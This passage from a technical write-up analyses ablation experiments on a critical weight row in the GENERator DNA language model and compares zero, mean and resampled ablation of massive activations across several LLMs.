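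They removed the row's output only at chosen positions and left the weights unchanged. They measured the loss on 100 windows of human DNA, each 512 bases long and preceded by a BOS token. They also had the model continue 96 DNA prompts and measured GC content, the share of G and C among the generated bases.

| Where the row's output remains | Loss | GC content |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (intact model) | 6.385 | 0.420 |
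| Nowhere | 8.754 | 0.307 |
| Everywhere except BOS | 8.722 | 0.292 |
| Only at BOS | 6.386 | 0.412 |
| Only at BOS (removed everywhere, then restored there) | 6.386 | 0.412 |
| Only at a matched position other than BOS | 8.754 | 0.307 |

The rescue fraction measures how much of the damage an intervention prevents:

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intervention}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

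Keeping only the BOS output gives

$$\frac{8.754 - 6.386}{8.754 - 6.385} = \frac{2.368}{2.369} \approx 0.9996$$

with a 95% interval of 0.998 to 1.002. Conversely, removing only the BOS output causes 98.6% of the full damage. Almost everything the row does for the loss, it does at a single position.

Preserving the BOS output and restoring it after a full ablation are the same intervention. Removing a row in layer 4 doesn't change the input to that layer, so the restored value equals the original. The matching losses show that the code works, but they aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

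The matched control position tests whether restoring the row's output at any single position would help. Restoring it there left the loss at 8.754. Tzanakakis and colleagues do not say how they matched this position to BOS. The row's output is largest at BOS, so the control probably restored a much smaller value. It therefore doesn't separate the importance of the position from that of the value's size. Writing the large BOS value at another position would separate them.

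The BOS token is the same in every window and attends only to itself, so the row's output there must be the same number for every DNA sequence. At the one position where the row matters, it therefore supplies a constant, as the massive activations in LLaMA2 do, and carries no information about the sequence. Other critical rows may work differently. Of the 20 models that Tzanakakis and colleagues ran on further inputs, five had a candidate whose extreme output was identical each time and stayed at a fixed position. In the other 15, the size of that output varied with the input.

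The experiment did not manipulate attention directly. The row's large output and the attention sink occur at the same position, but the experiment doesn't show that the row causes the sink or that losing the sink causes the damage. To test the latter, one could remove the row while holding every head's attention weights at their normal values.

### The fall in GC content

The drop in GC content from 0.420 to 0.307 may reflect general damage to the model rather than show that row 2371 controls the composition of the generated DNA. Tzanakakis and colleagues tested this by replacing the row's weights with a random direction and varying its length. At a length that raised the loss about as much as removing the row did, GC content fell by a similar amount, and it recovered as the damage decreased.

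The low GC content therefore doesn't depend on the row's learned direction and seems to be a symptom of the damage. Removing the row also made the model's predictions less varied and its sequences slightly more repetitive, though the model still produced only valid bases. GC content doesn't depend only on the size of the damage, because removing just the BOS output lowered GC content more than removing the whole row did, even though it raised the loss slightly less.

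The experiment doesn't settle whether the learned direction matters for normal predictions. Tzanakakis and colleagues tried only one random direction, and it didn't restore the model at any length they tested. Even at eight times the length of the original row, it did 84% as much damage as removing the row. This may only mean that the replacement wrote too small a value at BOS, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions usually has little overlap with any particular vector of hidden values. A more informative test would scale a replacement until it wrote exactly the original value at BOS.

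### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Zeroing is one of three common ways to ablate a component. Mean ablation replaces its output with an average, and resampled ablation replaces it with the output from another, randomly chosen text. If an output y has mean μ and standard deviation σ across texts, the average squared change is:

| Method | Average squared change in y |
|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² |
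| Mean | σ² |
| Resampled | 2σ² |

Zeroing removes both the constant part of a row's output and the part that varies with the text. Mean ablation and resampling keep the constant part and change only the varying part. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, the figures from Sun, Chen and colleagues imply that zeroing produces a squared change about 330 times that of mean ablation and 165 times that of resampling. An extreme row with a nearly constant output will therefore look far more important under zeroing than under the other two methods.

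Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, compared zero and mean ablation of massive activations in many models. They computed separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, using a different collection of text from the ones they tested on. Here are some of their perplexities on WikiText, with the increases converted to loss:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean | Rise in loss when zeroed |
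|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 | 963% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 457% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 | 391% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 | 122% |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 5.7% |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 4.6% |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 1.4% |

Mean ablation was harmless in all eight models, so these activations supply an essentially constant value. Zeroing them ranged from nearly harmless to catastrophic depending on the model, even though the activations in every model met the same definition of massive. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage most. It tended to do more damage in models whose activations rise sharply, stay level and then fall sharply, but Gemma-7B was an exception.

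Neither study resampled the activations. Replacing them with values from the same position in another text would probably have an effect similar to mean ablation. In LLaMA2-7B, two such values would typically differ by about 200, or 8% of the mean. A replacement from an ordinary position would be closer to zeroing, because it would remove the spike.

The choice of average matters for the same reason. If a hidden channel has a value of 1,000 at the first of 512 tokens and 0 at the rest, its average over all positions is about 2, so replacing every value with that average would nearly erase the spike. Averaging separately for each position would preserve it.

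This complicates the finding by Cherilyn and Safaai that replacing supernodes with their mean activation is catastrophic. They don't specify whether they averaged over all positions or separately for each one. Averaging over all positions may have erased a constant spike at the first token, but if they averaged separately for each position, the supernodes must carry information about the text. This ambiguity weakens the evidence that supernodes do more than supply constants. They also leave open whether supernodes are tied to massive activations or attention sinks.

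### States the model never meets

The later layers were trained on inputs that include the spike, so zeroing it gives them a first token unlike any in training, with its ordinary coordinates greatly enlarged. Attention heads that normally put most of their attention on this token may then shift it elsewhere and add unwanted information at every later position. Much of the measured damage can come from these responses rather than from the loss of anything the row contributed.

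The GENERator figures show that this correction is substantial. The intact model's loss is 1.933 lower than the loss from guessing evenly, and removing row 2371 raises the model's loss by 2.369. That increase can't measure the row's contribution, because the row would then account for 123% of what the model has learned about predicting DNA. A model that had lost all its information could still guess evenly, but the ablated model does worse than that. SmolLM2-1.7B probably does too without its candidate row. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 6.40 to about 10²⁴, while guessing evenly among a million tokens would give a perplexity of a million.

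Mean ablation avoids most of this problem, but it can make a row look unimportant when the model depends on the constant that row supplies. Anyone who plans to delete the row needs the result from zeroing, because deletion also removes the constant. In GENERator, adding the single missing number back at the BOS position would repair nearly all the damage.
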